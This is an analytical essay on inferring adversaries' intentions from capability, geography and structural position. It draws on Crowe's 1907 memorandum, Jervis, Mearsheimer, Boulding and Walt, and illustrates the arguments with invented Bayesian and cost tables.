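# Inferring an adversary's intentions from geography, capability and resources

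## Capability, intention and position in threat assessment

Threat assessment means judging who might harm a state, how badly, and how likely that is. Intelligence agencies and military staffs do most of it, and governments use the results to decide which weapons to buy, which allies to seek and where to station troops. Assessors can count an adversary's tanks and locate its ports and oilfields, but they can't observe its intentions directly, so they often try to infer them from its capabilities, geography and resources. Scholars of international politics have argued for decades about how much can be inferred this way.

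Canada and Cuba are both neighbors of the United States, both are far weaker than it is, and the same American ships and aircraft could reach either. Yet for most of the Cold War, Cuba's government armed against an American invasion and Canada's did not. *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (Wendt, 1992) makes this comparison and adds that British missiles had a different significance for the United States than Soviet missiles did, though either could have destroyed an American city.

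Weapons do not explain the difference, and geography hardly does. Wendt argues that states learn who their friends and enemies are by dealing with one another, and that this shared understanding determines whether they see another state's missiles as a threat. One can doubt this larger theory and still accept his narrower point that the distribution of power alone does not determine which states are friends and which are enemies. A sceptic might reply that Cuba's and Canada's positions were less alike than Wendt allows, since Cuba had allied itself with America's chief rival and Canada with America. But governments choose their alliances, so this objection still relies on something besides size and distance.

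### Four terms that come apart

*Capability* is what an actor could do with the forces, technology and resources it has or could soon have. *Intention* is what it plans to do, including what it would do if an opportunity arose. *Motive* is the reason it wants something, such as safety, wealth or prestige. *Structural position* is a state's location, neighbours, relative power and dependence on others. It does not include who leads the state, what they believe or how they have behaved.

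Capability, intention or position can change while the other two stay largely the same. France's capability jumped when it tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, but its borders and quarrels stayed the same. Between 1990 and 1993, all three of Poland's neighbours (East Germany, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia) ceased to exist and seven new ones replaced them, though Poland's own border did not move. When Donald Trump spoke in 2025 of making Canada the fifty-first state, Canadians had to reconsider American intentions, although the forces on either side of the border had changed little.

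Motive is the hardest to distinguish from intention. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) attributes Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to fear for its supplies, since a country that is not self-sufficient has to worry that its imports will stop in wartime. Jervis argues that this motive for conquest would have disappeared if an international authority could have guaranteed access to supplies. Japan might have invaded the same places if it had wanted glory instead, so expansion does not prove greed, though an invasion driven by fear is no milder for the people invaded.

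Two labels classify states by motive. A *security-seeking state* wants to keep what it has and arms itself only because it fears others. An *expansionist state* would take more territory or influence even if it felt safe. So far as Jervis's explanation holds, Japan fits neither label very well, because it took territory it might not have wanted in a safer world.

### Threat as a product

Defence analysts commonly say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the adage to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it like this:

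Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, a heavily armed friend scores close to nothing, as does a bitter enemy with no means of attack. If the two were added, the friend would still score as half a threat. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 1, a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.05 give 0.045, as do a capability of 0.05 and an intent of 0.9. A government can therefore remove a threat by reducing either factor. Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed reducing capability by handing weapons over to the custody of the United Nations. As Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat ended instead when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent, while the capability remained.

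Singer's formula concerns perception, and both terms on its right-hand side are estimates, so the perceived threat can rise or fall even when the adversary has not changed. In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, Lin quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that earlier American guesses about the number of enemy missiles "were way off". Satellite photographs had by then shown the actual number. Johnson said the United States had been building weapons it did not need in response to unwarranted fears.

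Multiplying capability by intent gives only a loose measure of threat, because intent has no unit. A more serious problem is that the two factors may not be independent. An analyst with no direct evidence of an adversary's plans may raise the estimate of intent in proportion to the adversary's forces, which counts capability twice. If the forces double, the perceived threat then quadruples, although the analyst has learned only one new fact.

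Military practice tends towards the mistake of substituting capability analysis for intent analysis. *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011) is a collection of essays for the US defence community on how to judge intent. In one of them, Gary Schaub of the Air War College examined the American manual on joint intelligence. He found that it urges officers to go beyond capabilities and predict what the enemy will do, but gives them little help in doing so. It also indirectly encourages the substitution by remarking that intelligence products usually reflect enemy capabilities and vulnerabilities. Schaub grants that capabilities are some evidence of intent, since a state has some reason for buying what it buys. But he argues that they don't show the conditions under which the state would use them, which are political.

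### Three kinds of intention

A single number for intent also hides differences of kind. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo's comparison of how leaders and intelligence agencies judged their adversaries, sorts political intentions into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo. An expansionist adversary is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. A status quo adversary wants only to keep its relative position. An opportunistic adversary would like the distribution of power to shift in its favour but does not seek the change. It may have contingency plans for seizing a chance, but it does not act on them while the expected losses look high.

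These categories describe a state's plans but not its motives, so a state that seeks security may come to hold expansionist intentions, as Japan did in Jervis's account. They also don't specify how much territory a state wants, since an expansionist or opportunistic state may want one province or a continent.

An opportunistic power is the hardest to classify because its conduct depends on circumstances, particularly the observer's own strength. While its neighbours are well defended, it trades and keeps its treaties, as a status quo power would. If a neighbour collapses or an ally withdraws, it acts aggressively and begins to look like an expansionist. Years of good behaviour under strong deterrence are therefore poor evidence of what it would do under weak deterrence. Even a stolen plan of attack would be weak evidence of its intentions, since the general staffs of status quo powers draw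 up such plans too.

People who disagree about an adversary's intentions can cite the same long peace to support opposite defence policies. Someone who thinks the adversary is opportunistic will credit strong defences with keeping the peace, while someone who thinks it is content will call those defences a waste.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Political scientists use *anarchy* for the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law. An anarchic world can be quite orderly, but states in it cannot rely on a higher authority to protect them. Jervis explains the effect of anarchy with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have stag than rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself. Distrust alone can spoil the hunt, even though the hunters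 want the same thing. States also face the problem that a government content with things as they are cannot bind its successors to stay content.

Under anarchy, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. Jervis contrasts this *security dilemma* with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct, because the German fleet was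 indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by Jervis, has the same blind spot. It considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, Britain would gain a "defensive advantage"; if only Russia built, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage"; if both built, the advantages would cancel out, at some expense. The memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis observes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. It also did not explain why a British railway would be defensive but a Russian one offensive.

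The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on a state's position. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so its minister Metternich claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states. Jervis concludes that Austria, unlike Britain, had to threaten or harm others to protect itself. He attributes the difference partly to Britain's political stability, since revolutions abroad did not spread there, while Austria feared that they would spread to its own territory. A neighbour who judged Austria only by its interference in other states could easily have mistaken its fear for a desire to expand.

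### Weighing the evidence

For an assessor, the security dilemma means that a frightened state and a predatory one may both arm. Whether the arming counts as evidence of hostility, and for how much, depends on how much likelier it is from one than from the other. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it reads:

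odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the adversary is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the adversary is not. The odds before seeing the evidence should start from a *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs across a whole class of cases.

Take invented figures. Suppose that one state in ten in some class of rivals turns out to be hostile, which gives odds of 1 to 9. This rival has just raised several new tank divisions. A hostile state would do that with a probability of 0.9, and a merely nervous one with a probability of 0.6. Then:

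1/9 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of one in seven, or about 14 per cent, up from 10 per cent. The tanks are some evidence of hostility, but far from enough to establish it. An assessor who started from even odds and gave the tanks the same weight would arrive at 60 per cent. The two assessors disagree about the base rate, though they might argue about the tanks.

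Evidence that hostile and non-hostile states would produce equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an assessment, however alarming it looks. The good behaviour of a well-deterred opportunist has a ratio close to 1. Costly signals, which are actions that an actor with the opposite intention would find too expensive or risky to imitate, have ratios much further from 1. The denominator is the easiest part of the ratio to get wrong because it requires a guess about what a non-hostile government in the adversary's place would do. An analyst who bases that guess on what his own government would do is mirror-imaging, or assuming that the adversary thinks as he does.

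Yarhi-Milo notes that under Bayes' rule, contrary evidence should always change people's beliefs somewhat, or at least lower their confidence, but some decision-makers do not revise their views even when valuable and costly information contradicts them.

### Plans that do not exist yet

According to Lin, analysts estimate these probabilities from intercepted communications, photographs, agents' reports, the adversary's documents and its leaders' speeches. They write for policymakers who must allocate money and forces. Lin says judgments about intent are generally less certain than judgments about capability, especially where a build-up takes years, and that intent can change faster than capability. Policymakers tend to regard an assessment that admits large uncertainty as useless, so analysts have a reason to express less doubt than they feel. Many analysts also believe they have a duty to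 present the worst case, which is rarely the most likely one.

Better spying would solve only part of this problem. An agent could discover a missile's range or photograph a signed order to attack, because both already exist. But the intention that matters most to a defence planner may be what a government will do in five years, if a neighbour weakens, under a leader who has not yet taken office. Jervis notes that in the meantime minds can change, new leaders can come to power, values can shift, and new opportunities and dangers can arise. Spies cannot discover that future decision because nobody has made it yet. Even the adversary's own ministers could only forecast it, and they would have to take into account how the state now assessing them will behave in the meantime.

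## The argument from a state's position to its hostility

Some officials and scholars infer a state's intentions from things that change slowly, such as coastlines, populations and fleets, because spies cannot discover a decision that has not yet been made. The best-known attempt is Eyre Crowe's *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, dated 1 January 1907. Crowe was a senior clerk in the British Foreign Office who had grown up in Germany and had a German mother and a German wife. Grey, the Foreign Secretary, called the memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the Prime Minister and four other ministers.

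Crowe wrote just after a quarrel over Morocco. Britain and France had settled their colonial disputes in 1904, in an agreement known as the Entente. In 1905 Germany threatened France over French plans for Morocco, and Crowe believed Germany's real aim was to break up the Entente. The threat drew Britain and France closer instead. Crowe wanted to find out whether the resulting antagonism between Britain and Germany was a passing incident or a sign of "some deep-seated natural opposition".

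### Britain's island position

Crowe began with Britain's geography. Britain was an island with overseas colonies, it imported its food, and it could not survive as an independent state without command of the sea. But a navy that strong made Britain "the neighbour of every country accessible by sea", so every such country had reason to fear it, and a coalition of them could overthrow it. Crowe concluded that Britain was safe only while its policy served interests that most other countries shared, first national independence and then free trade. Britain therefore had to be "the natural enemy of any country threatening the independence of others".

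Crowe concluded from history that such threats usually came from a neighbouring state that was militarily powerful, economically efficient and ambitious. Britain had habitually sided against the strongest state or group of the day, and he thought its opposition to any would-be dictator of Europe "assumes almost the form of a law of nature".

This law predicts that Britain will oppose a state that is both strong and ambitious, but Britain's geography cannot show whether Germany is ambitious. Crowe recognized this and wrote that anyone applying the law to Germany would have to ask whether Germany was in fact aiming at hegemony, meaning political dominance over the other powers.

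Someone who wanted to skip that question would have to rely on the *inference claim*, which holds that structural position and capability reveal hostile intention. For Germany in 1907 it would run roughly as follows:

1. Germany has, or will soon have, the strength to dominate Europe.
2. Germany would gain safety, land or trade by dominating it.
3. A state that could dominate its region, and would gain by doing so, will try.
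4. Therefore Germany intends to dominate Europe, and is hostile to Britain, which could not remain independent beside a dominant Germany.

An assessor can check the first premise by counting and can at least argue about the second with maps and trade figures. The conclusion depends mostly on the third, which is the hardest to defend. Crowe relied on evidence about Germany in particular and did not assert the third premise as a general rule.

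### Twenty years of German conduct

Crowe drew part of this evidence from Prussian history. He treated the German Empire as the heir of Prussia, which had deliberately made itself a great power by conquest, from Frederick the Great's seizure of Silesia to the taking of Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. He also cited the widespread demand in Germany for colonies and a fleet to hold them together.

The larger part was a survey of Anglo-German quarrels since 1884, when Bismarck, the German chancellor, began competing for colonies. Crowe saw the same pattern in all of them. The German government began with a hostile act, British ministers were indignant but gave way, both sides declared that they were friends again, and before long another quarrel began. In the Cameroons, a German agent seized territory while carrying British letters of recommendation to the local people. In New Guinea, Germany persuaded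 Britain to postpone an occupation it had already announced, and then raised its own flag over some of the same land. Crowe compared German policy since 1890 to professional blackmail, in which the demands grow each time the victim pays.

He thought the remedy was to refuse concessions, because this had worked with France, which had behaved in much the same way. By his account, French governments had pressed Britain for concessions from 1882 until 1898, when Britain refused to give way at Fashoda on the upper Nile and the two countries came close to war. France was resentful for a time, then behaved better and signed the 1904 agreement with Britain.

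All of this is an argument from Germany's conduct, not its position. If Germany had had the same location and rate of growth but had spent those twenty years settling disputes politely, Crowe would have lost most of his case.

Germany's record was also evidence against the most alarming interpretation of it, which was that Germany was carrying out a deliberate plan to dominate Europe and then the world. Crowe granted that some of his contemporaries might be right to believe this, but found "one obvious flaw" in their argument. Such a plan could succeed only if Britain suspected nothing until Germany was ready, so a competent schemer would have done everything possible to win British friendship in the meantime. Germany had instead been offending Britain for two decades. By Bayes' rule, this behaviour should lower the odds of a deliberate plan, because it is more likely from a muddled government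 than from a patient conspirator.

One could answer Crowe from his own evidence. Bullying had worked, since Britain gave way each time and seemed to bear no grudge, so a schemer might have kept doing it. But the gains, such as Samoa and a strip of African coast, were small compared with British neutrality in a European war, so the flaw remains, though it looks less obvious than Crowe thought.

### "No actual necessity"

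Crowe ended with two hypotheses. In the first, Germany was definitely aiming at political hegemony and supremacy at sea, and would ultimately threaten Britain's existence. In the second, Germany had no clear-cut ambition and was spreading its trade and culture wherever it peacefully could, while waiting to see whether great changes in the world might bring it more. The Germany of the second hypothesis resembles the opportunistic state in Yarhi-Milo's classification.

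Crowe believed that the two hypotheses covered every possibility, but neither describes a Germany that armed mainly because it was afraid. The omission is odd because elsewhere in the paper he attributes Bismarck's conduct to dread of a Franco-Russian coalition.

Crowe doubted that anyone could choose between the hypotheses with much certainty, but he argued that a British government had "no actual necessity" to choose. Unplanned growth might at any stage turn into deliberate design, and a Germany that became dominant without planning to would be as formidable as one that had planned it.

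This is the *precaution claim*, which holds that a state need not know an adversary's intention, because capability alone should decide how it prepares. Its premises differ from those of the inference claim:

1. A dominant Germany would endanger Britain, however it came to be dominant.
2. Britain cannot be sure of Germany's intentions, which may also change for the worse.
3. A single policy would protect Britain under either hypothesis.
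4. That policy would be worth its cost under either hypothesis.
5. Therefore Britain should adopt the policy without deciding which hypothesis is true.

A person can accept all of this and still believe that Germany is probably harmless, just as a householder can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The claim that Britain should guard against Germany is easy to confuse with the claim that Germany is hostile, because both can lead to a larger navy. A minister told that Britain must build warships against Germany may conclude that the Foreign Office has found Germany hostile, when its officials may have found only that Germany is large.

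Crowe argued openly for the first three premises. He argued less for the fourth, but he made it easier to accept by recommending a fairly mild policy. In his view, Britain should not wish for a weak Germany, since France and Russia might then dominate the Continent. It should not obstruct German trade, coaling stations or peaceful expansion unless these harmed British interests or those of countries to which Britain had treaty obligations. It should also not try to dictate the size of the German fleet. He wrote that an independent state settled such matters for itself, and that trying to dictate them was as likely as anything to make Germany keep building ships. Britain should instead lay down two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the race was hopeless. The main change he wanted was for Britain to stop making concessions for which it got nothing in return.

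Crowe thought that Germany would be wise to build a powerful navy under either hypothesis, which limits how much the building could reveal about its intentions. His policy therefore responded mainly to what Germany did. Britain would show goodwill until the first sign of harm to British or allied interests, and then firmly oppose Germany.

Leaving the choice open may also have had a bureaucratic purpose. A Classics of Strategy essay treats the memorandum mainly as an attempt to build agreement within the Foreign Office. Officials who disagreed about Germany could all support a policy that followed from both hypotheses.

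### Sanderson's reply and the cat in the cupboard

Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office's permanent staff, had carried out much of the policy that Crowe was criticising. His successor, Charles Hardinge, gave him a copy of the memorandum and was surprised to receive a defence of Germany, dated 21 February 1907. *British Documents on the Origins of the War* (Gooch and Temperley, 1928) prints it with Crowe's marginal replies.

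Sanderson reviewed the incidents and found more ordinary explanations for many of them. The French foreign minister had ignored Germany when he began operations in Morocco, and the Germans were extremely sensitive about being ignored. German protests against British searches at sea during the Boer War were rude, but Britain had seized three German mail ships almost at once and found nothing incriminating on the two it searched thoroughly. Sanderson thought the British would have called such treatment intolerable.

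Sanderson also supplied the hypothesis that Crowe had left out. Germany had been a great power for only thirty-five years, and it had a "constant feeling of insecurity" because of the powerful and discontented neighbours on either side. That could explain much of its scheming even if it had no plan to dominate Europe. He thought the British Empire must look to a foreigner reading British newspapers like a "huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. In his view, a country that treated every change as a threat was nearly as open to criticism as one that treated every change as an opportunity.

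Crowe did not change his view of the history, and wrote that Sanderson's account of the Transvaal confirmed his own theory of blackmail. Sanderson hoped that German public opinion would come to restrain the government, but Crowe replied that it would not be prudent to plan on it. Yet they largely agreed about policy. Sanderson wanted Britain to make no important concession without getting something in return, and to show goodwill towards German expansion wherever it did Britain no harm. Crowe noted beside this passage that he had said practically the same.

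This agreement gives some support to the third premise of the precaution claim, since two officials with very different views of Germany recommended nearly the same policy. The support is limited because the policy was loosely worded. Crowe wanted "the most unbending determination" in defence of British interests, while Sanderson warned against "pure obstruction", and a real dispute over a port or a railway could have quickly divided them.

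Lord Fitzmaurice, a junior minister, made a shorter criticism in a note signed "F." that he added to the memorandum. He asked whether Crowe had allowed enough for the "restless and uncertain personal character" of Kaiser Wilhelm II, whom he compared to a cat in a cupboard that might jump out anywhere. Fitzmaurice wrote that a different emperor and a different minister would change the whole situation in a moment.

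If he was right, the inference claim is doubtful. Germany's coastline, army and need for trade would have been the same the day after such a change, so they could not have determined its intentions. But his note somewhat strengthens the precaution claim, because a sudden change of ruler can also be for the worse.

The British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Frank Lascelles, was more reassuring about the Kaiser in his report for 1906. He noted that the Kaiser had kept the peace for nineteen years on the throne, though he had had more than one opportunity to go to war. Crowe wrote in the margin that the Kaiser had never had a reasonable certainty of winning. The nineteen years of peace could not show whether the Kaiser's intentions were peaceful, because a well-deterred opportunist would also have kept the peace.

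### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer has built a modern theory that needs no history of German conduct. He is a *structural realist*, one of a school that explains rivalry between states by their position in an anarchic world and pays little attention to their leaders or beliefs. In an interview, Mearsheimer (2006), in *Conversations in International Relations*, gives his five assumptions:

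1. The international system is anarchic.
2. States want to survive.
3. No state can be certain of other states' intentions.
4. Every state has some offensive military capability.
5. States act rationally.

Mearsheimer argues that states will fear one another under these assumptions, even though he does not assume that any state is hostile. Each state faces others that have the means to attack it and may want to, now or someday, and it has no authority to call for help if they do. He calls the lack of such an authority the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. Rational states that want to survive will all see that their best protection is to be especially powerful, so they try to gain power at one another's expense.

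Like the precaution claim, the argument starts from ignorance about intentions. But because it applies to every great power, it ends in a prediction that any of them able to dominate its region will try to, out of fear and even if it is not unusually greedy. This prediction is close to the third premise of the inference claim. An official who accepted the theory in 1907 could have predicted a rival's behavior without Crowe's survey.

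Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism, drew a weaker conclusion from similar assumptions. According to a VQR review of Mearsheimer's work, Waltz held that a state may be content with the power it has if the existing balance is preventing war. *The Best Defense*, another review, in The National Interest, describes structural realists as split over whether states "satisfice", or stop when they have enough.

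According to Mearsheimer, Waltz claims to need only two assumptions, anarchy and the wish to survive, but these are not enough to explain why states compete. If states wanted only to survive, none would have any reason to attack or to fear attack. Competition starts only if there is some chance that an aggressive state exists or will exist. Mearsheimer seems right about this, but his correction makes even the most structural of these theories depend on a belief about intentions, if only the belief that some state could be aggressive.

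The two theorists disagree mainly about how much power makes a state safe. More power deters attack, but it can also unite other states in opposition. Crowe discussed an article by the German editor Hans Delbrück that made this point. Delbrück thought that unless Germany openly gave up any idea of extending its frontiers, it would face the kind of coalition that had ruined Louis XIV and Napoleon. He reasoned from Germany's position, as a structural realist would, and concluded that Germany should show restraint. To infer hostility from position, an assessor must also show that a bid for dominance looks worthwhile to the state, and Mearsheimer's five assumptions don't establish that by themselves.

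Other critics have questioned the assumptions directly. Slenzok (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that the assumptions of uncertainty, the primacy of survival and rationality are each either far-fetched or too weak to support the conclusion. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praises the theory as a major advance but thinks its pessimism is not fully justified, partly because it gives little weight to institutions and domestic politics.

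Uncertainty is the assumption that matters most for threat assessment. Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Even if he is right, an uncertain assessor may still think hostility very unlikely or quite likely. The precaution claim implies that this difference should not affect policy.

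### Putting prices on precaution

A small table of invented figures can test that implication, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. Guarding means arming and seeking allies against the rival, and accommodating means letting it grow and treating it as a partner.

| Invented costs | Rival is expansionist | Rival is security-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 20 | 30 |
| Accommodate | 100 | 0 |

A government that guards against an expansionist state loses 20 on the forces and alliances that hold that state back. If the state is security-seeking, the government loses 30, because it spends money on the forces and also gets into a needless quarrel. Accommodation loses nothing if the state is security-seeking but is a disaster if it is expansionist.

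Let *p* be the probability that the rival is expansionist. Guarding has the lower expected cost when

20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) < 100*p*

which simplifies to 30 < 110*p*, or *p* > 3/11. Guarding is better only if the probability of expansionism exceeds about 27 per cent.

Estimates of intention therefore affect which policy is better, so assessors have reason to argue about them, contrary to the precaution claim. The two assessors who saw the same new tank divisions need opposite policies. The one who began from a base rate of one in ten ended at about 14 per cent. At that probability, guarding has an expected loss of nearly 29 and accommodating about 14, so this assessor should accommodate. The one who began from even odds ended at 60 per cent, where the expected loss is 24 for guarding and 60 for accommodating, so this assessor should guard.

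A defender of the claim can reply by changing the numbers. If accommodating an expansionist state means the end of national independence, the loss might be 1,000, and the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. Crowe's mild policy changes a different cell. If a state can guard itself without provoking much of a quarrel, so that the loss from guarding against a harmless rival is only 5, the threshold in the original table falls to about 6 per cent. Either change makes precaution reasonable on weak evidence, though the threshold stays above zero. At a threshold of 3 per cent, Britain in 1907 would have had reason to guard against France and Russia as well as Germany, which it hardly had the resources to do all at once.

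If, as Crowe argued, harmless growth may turn into design, the zero in the bottom right-hand corner should be higher. Suppose an accommodated security-seeking state may later become expansionist, with a loss of 100 if it does. Once the chance of that reaches 30 per cent, guarding is at least as good as accommodating in both columns, and the state's present intention no longer affects the choice. But estimating that chance requires a judgement about the state's later intention.

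Mearsheimer weighs consequences too when he considers an actual decision. His interviewer suggested that uncertainty about the distant future justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq, since nobody could be sure what a nuclear-armed Iraq would do in fifteen years. Mearsheimer answered that he would prefer a world in which only the United States had nuclear weapons, but he had opposed the war because he expected it to be a disaster and thought a cost-benefit analysis favoured containment. His argument also relied on his judgement that Saddam Hussein would neither use nuclear weapons against the United States nor give them to terrorists, because American retaliation would destroy him.

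### When guarding creates the danger

The table treats *p* as a fixed fact about the rival. But under the security dilemma, guarding may raise *p*, because a frightened security-seeking state may arm in turn or even decide to seize a buffer while it still can. It would then have expansionist plans even though it wanted only safety, as Japan did in Jervis's account. Crowe accepted a version of this when he warned that dictating the size of the German fleet would spur German shipbuilding.

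Suppose that *p* starts at 20 per cent. The government should accommodate, because its expected loss is 20 if it accommodates and 28 if it guards. It guards anyway, and the rival's reaction raises *p* to 40 per cent. Guarding is now the right policy, with an expected loss of 26 against 40 for accommodating, and the officials who urged it from the beginning appear to have been right. But the government's own policy has raised its lowest available expected loss from 20 to 26.

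A real government would find it very hard to tell this from an accurate forecast. Historians have the same trouble with Crowe. Classics of Strategy divides his later readers into those who think he foresaw the conflict with Germany and those who think he helped cause it by hardening the Foreign Office against Germany. The outbreak of war in 1914 fits both views, so it does little to decide between them.

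Mearsheimer's interviewer made the same objection, that states which assume the worst can create the situation they fear. The interviewer cited Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who cut the forces best suited to surprise attack and gradually persuaded the West that he meant no harm. Mearsheimer did not deny that states sometimes miss chances for peace, but he argued that they must compete anyway, because a state that misjudges a rival's future intentions may not survive to correct the mistake. He thought Soviet weakness and collapse had ended the rivalry, and that Gorbachev's reassurance had done little.

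His reply is strongest where one mistake would be fatal and a state cannot rearm in time. It is weaker where a government can accommodate a little, watch what happens and reverse course, as Britain could while its fleet was well ahead of Germany's. Mearsheimer also demanded that his critics explain how a state could prove that its intentions were benign and would stay so. He admitted that his theory would suffer "a mortal blow" if they could show that states can communicate their intentions.

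## What geography says about intent

Geography is the part of a state's structural position that changes least and is easiest to observe. People who cite it as evidence of a threat may mean that it limits what the state can do, that it gives the state motives, or that it reveals what the state intends. Inferring intentions from geography requires the third claim, but much of the evidence offered for that claim supports only the first or second.

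The plain that runs from Germany into Russia has few natural barriers, so armies can cross it in either direction. Napoleon and Hitler both invaded Russia across it, which gives a government in Moscow a reason to want weak or friendly states to its west. But Moscow can pursue that goal in more than one way. In 1955 the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from eastern Austria in return for Austrian neutrality. The next year it sent tanks into Hungary when Hungary tried to become neutral too. Someone who knew only the map could have explained why Moscow cared about both countries, but not predicted that it would leave one and invade the other.

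### Distance and water

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the claim about limits its standard form in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). A state is strongest at home and gets weaker with distance, because it has to move and supply its forces and protect the route. Boulding called the rate of decline the *loss-of-strength gradient*. In its simplest form:

strength at a distance = strength at home − (gradient × distance)

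In a hypothetical case, two states have capitals 1,000 kilometres apart. State A has a strength of 100 at home and State B has 70, and each loses 5 units for every 100 kilometres it advances.

| Distance from A's capital | A's strength | B's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 100 | 20 |
| 500 km | 75 | 45 |
| 800 km | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 km (B's capital) | 50 | 70 |

A is much the stronger state, but it would lose a battle at B's capital, where its strength would be 50 against B's 70. The two are equally strong 800 kilometres from A. If A builds a railway that halves the rate at which it loses strength with distance, it arrives at B's capital with a strength of 75 and can win there, although its army is no larger and the distance is the same. In 1903, British officers worried that a Russian railway to Seistan would have this kind of effect.

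In practice, military strength declines less regularly with distance than this, and the limits that geography sets depend on technology and alliances. Mountains make strength decline faster, while a base on an ally's territory lets a distant state begin from much closer. A nuclear missile loses almost no destructive power over 8,000 kilometres, though it cannot occupy a city.

Before the railway, A would have left B alone whether or not it wanted B's territory. Its restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence about its intentions, just as an opportunist's restraint is when it is well deterred.

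In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argues that large bodies of water severely weaken an attacking army, an effect he calls the "stopping power of water". The troops have to cross in ships, land on a defended shore with few heavy weapons, and then depend on more ships for supplies. The Normandy landings of 1944 succeeded, but most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union at the time. Mearsheimer concludes that no state can realistically dominate the whole world, and that a great power can at most hope to dominate its own region and keep any rival from dominating another.

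Water is a much greater obstacle to armies than to navies and merchant ships, so Crowe could describe the sea that protected Britain as also making it a neighbour of every coastal country. In Boulding's terms, the loss-of-strength gradient at sea is shallow for trade, raids and blockades, but an invading army's strength drops sharply at the beach.

If Mearsheimer is right, an island power's restraint overseas is weak evidence that it is content. The United States has never tried to annex a European country, but an American government that wanted to do so would have had to cross the Atlantic and face several well-armed states.

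### What an ocean does to motives

Some writers think a sea border also changes what a state wants. Sarah Paine, a historian formerly at the US Naval War College, argues in *By Land or by Sea* (2025) that states with an "oceanic moat" are relatively safe from invasion and can concentrate on getting richer. They see money as the source of power and pursue it through industry and trade. Continental states, she argues, put their resources into armies to protect their borders and conquer their neighbours, and their despots invent foreign threats to justify repression at home.

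Japan is an awkward case for this. It had a moat and invaded China anyway, and Jervis traces that expansion partly to its dependence on imports, which is itself a result of living on islands with little oil or iron. After 1945 Japan had the same islands and the same dependence, and it grew rich by trading. Its geography gave it a lasting need for foreign supplies, and its governments first tried to meet that need by conquest and later by commerce. (American occupation and protection had a great deal to do with the change, but neither was a feature of the islands.)

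The evidence is better on how other states have reacted to land and sea powers. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, used five centuries of alliances to test a common reading of balance-of-power theory, that great powers nearly always ally against the strongest among them. They found that coalitions against the leading power were frequent within Europe but much rarer against the leading sea power in the global system. When power at sea became more concentrated, the opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), reports that European powers allied against a leading land power when it came close to dominating the continent, but not when it was weaker.

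Levy and Thompson explain the difference partly by motive, since they think sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. But Mearsheimer's argument about water predicts much the same pattern. If a sea power can't land and supply an army large enough to conquer France, the French have less reason to join a coalition against that power, whatever its intentions. The alliance record alone does not show whether sea powers were less greedy or only less able to conquer.

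The European half of the finding is also hard to interpret, because Louis XIV and Napoleon led the strongest land power of their day and had also been invading their neighbours. The coalitions against them may have been reacting to those invasions as much as to French strength and location.

### Proximity as one of four sources of threat

Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against threats, which are not the same as concentrations of power. He listed four sources of threat:

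1. Aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as population, industry and wealth.
2. Geographic proximity.
3. Offensive power, meaning forces suited to attacking other states' territory.
4. Aggressive intentions, as other states perceive them.

Walt used the list to explain why so many rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War. The Soviet Union was much closer to Western Europe and Japan, had large armies suited to invasion, and looked more aggressive. If states balanced against power alone, Western Europe and Japan should have leaned towards Moscow, because the United States and its allies were far richer than the Soviet bloc.

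Walt lists proximity and intention as separate factors that can vary independently. If a state's location were enough to reveal its intentions, the fourth item on his list, intention, would be redundant. An assessor who rates a neighbour as aggressive because it is near has counted proximity twice, the same mistake as counting capability twice in Singer's formula.

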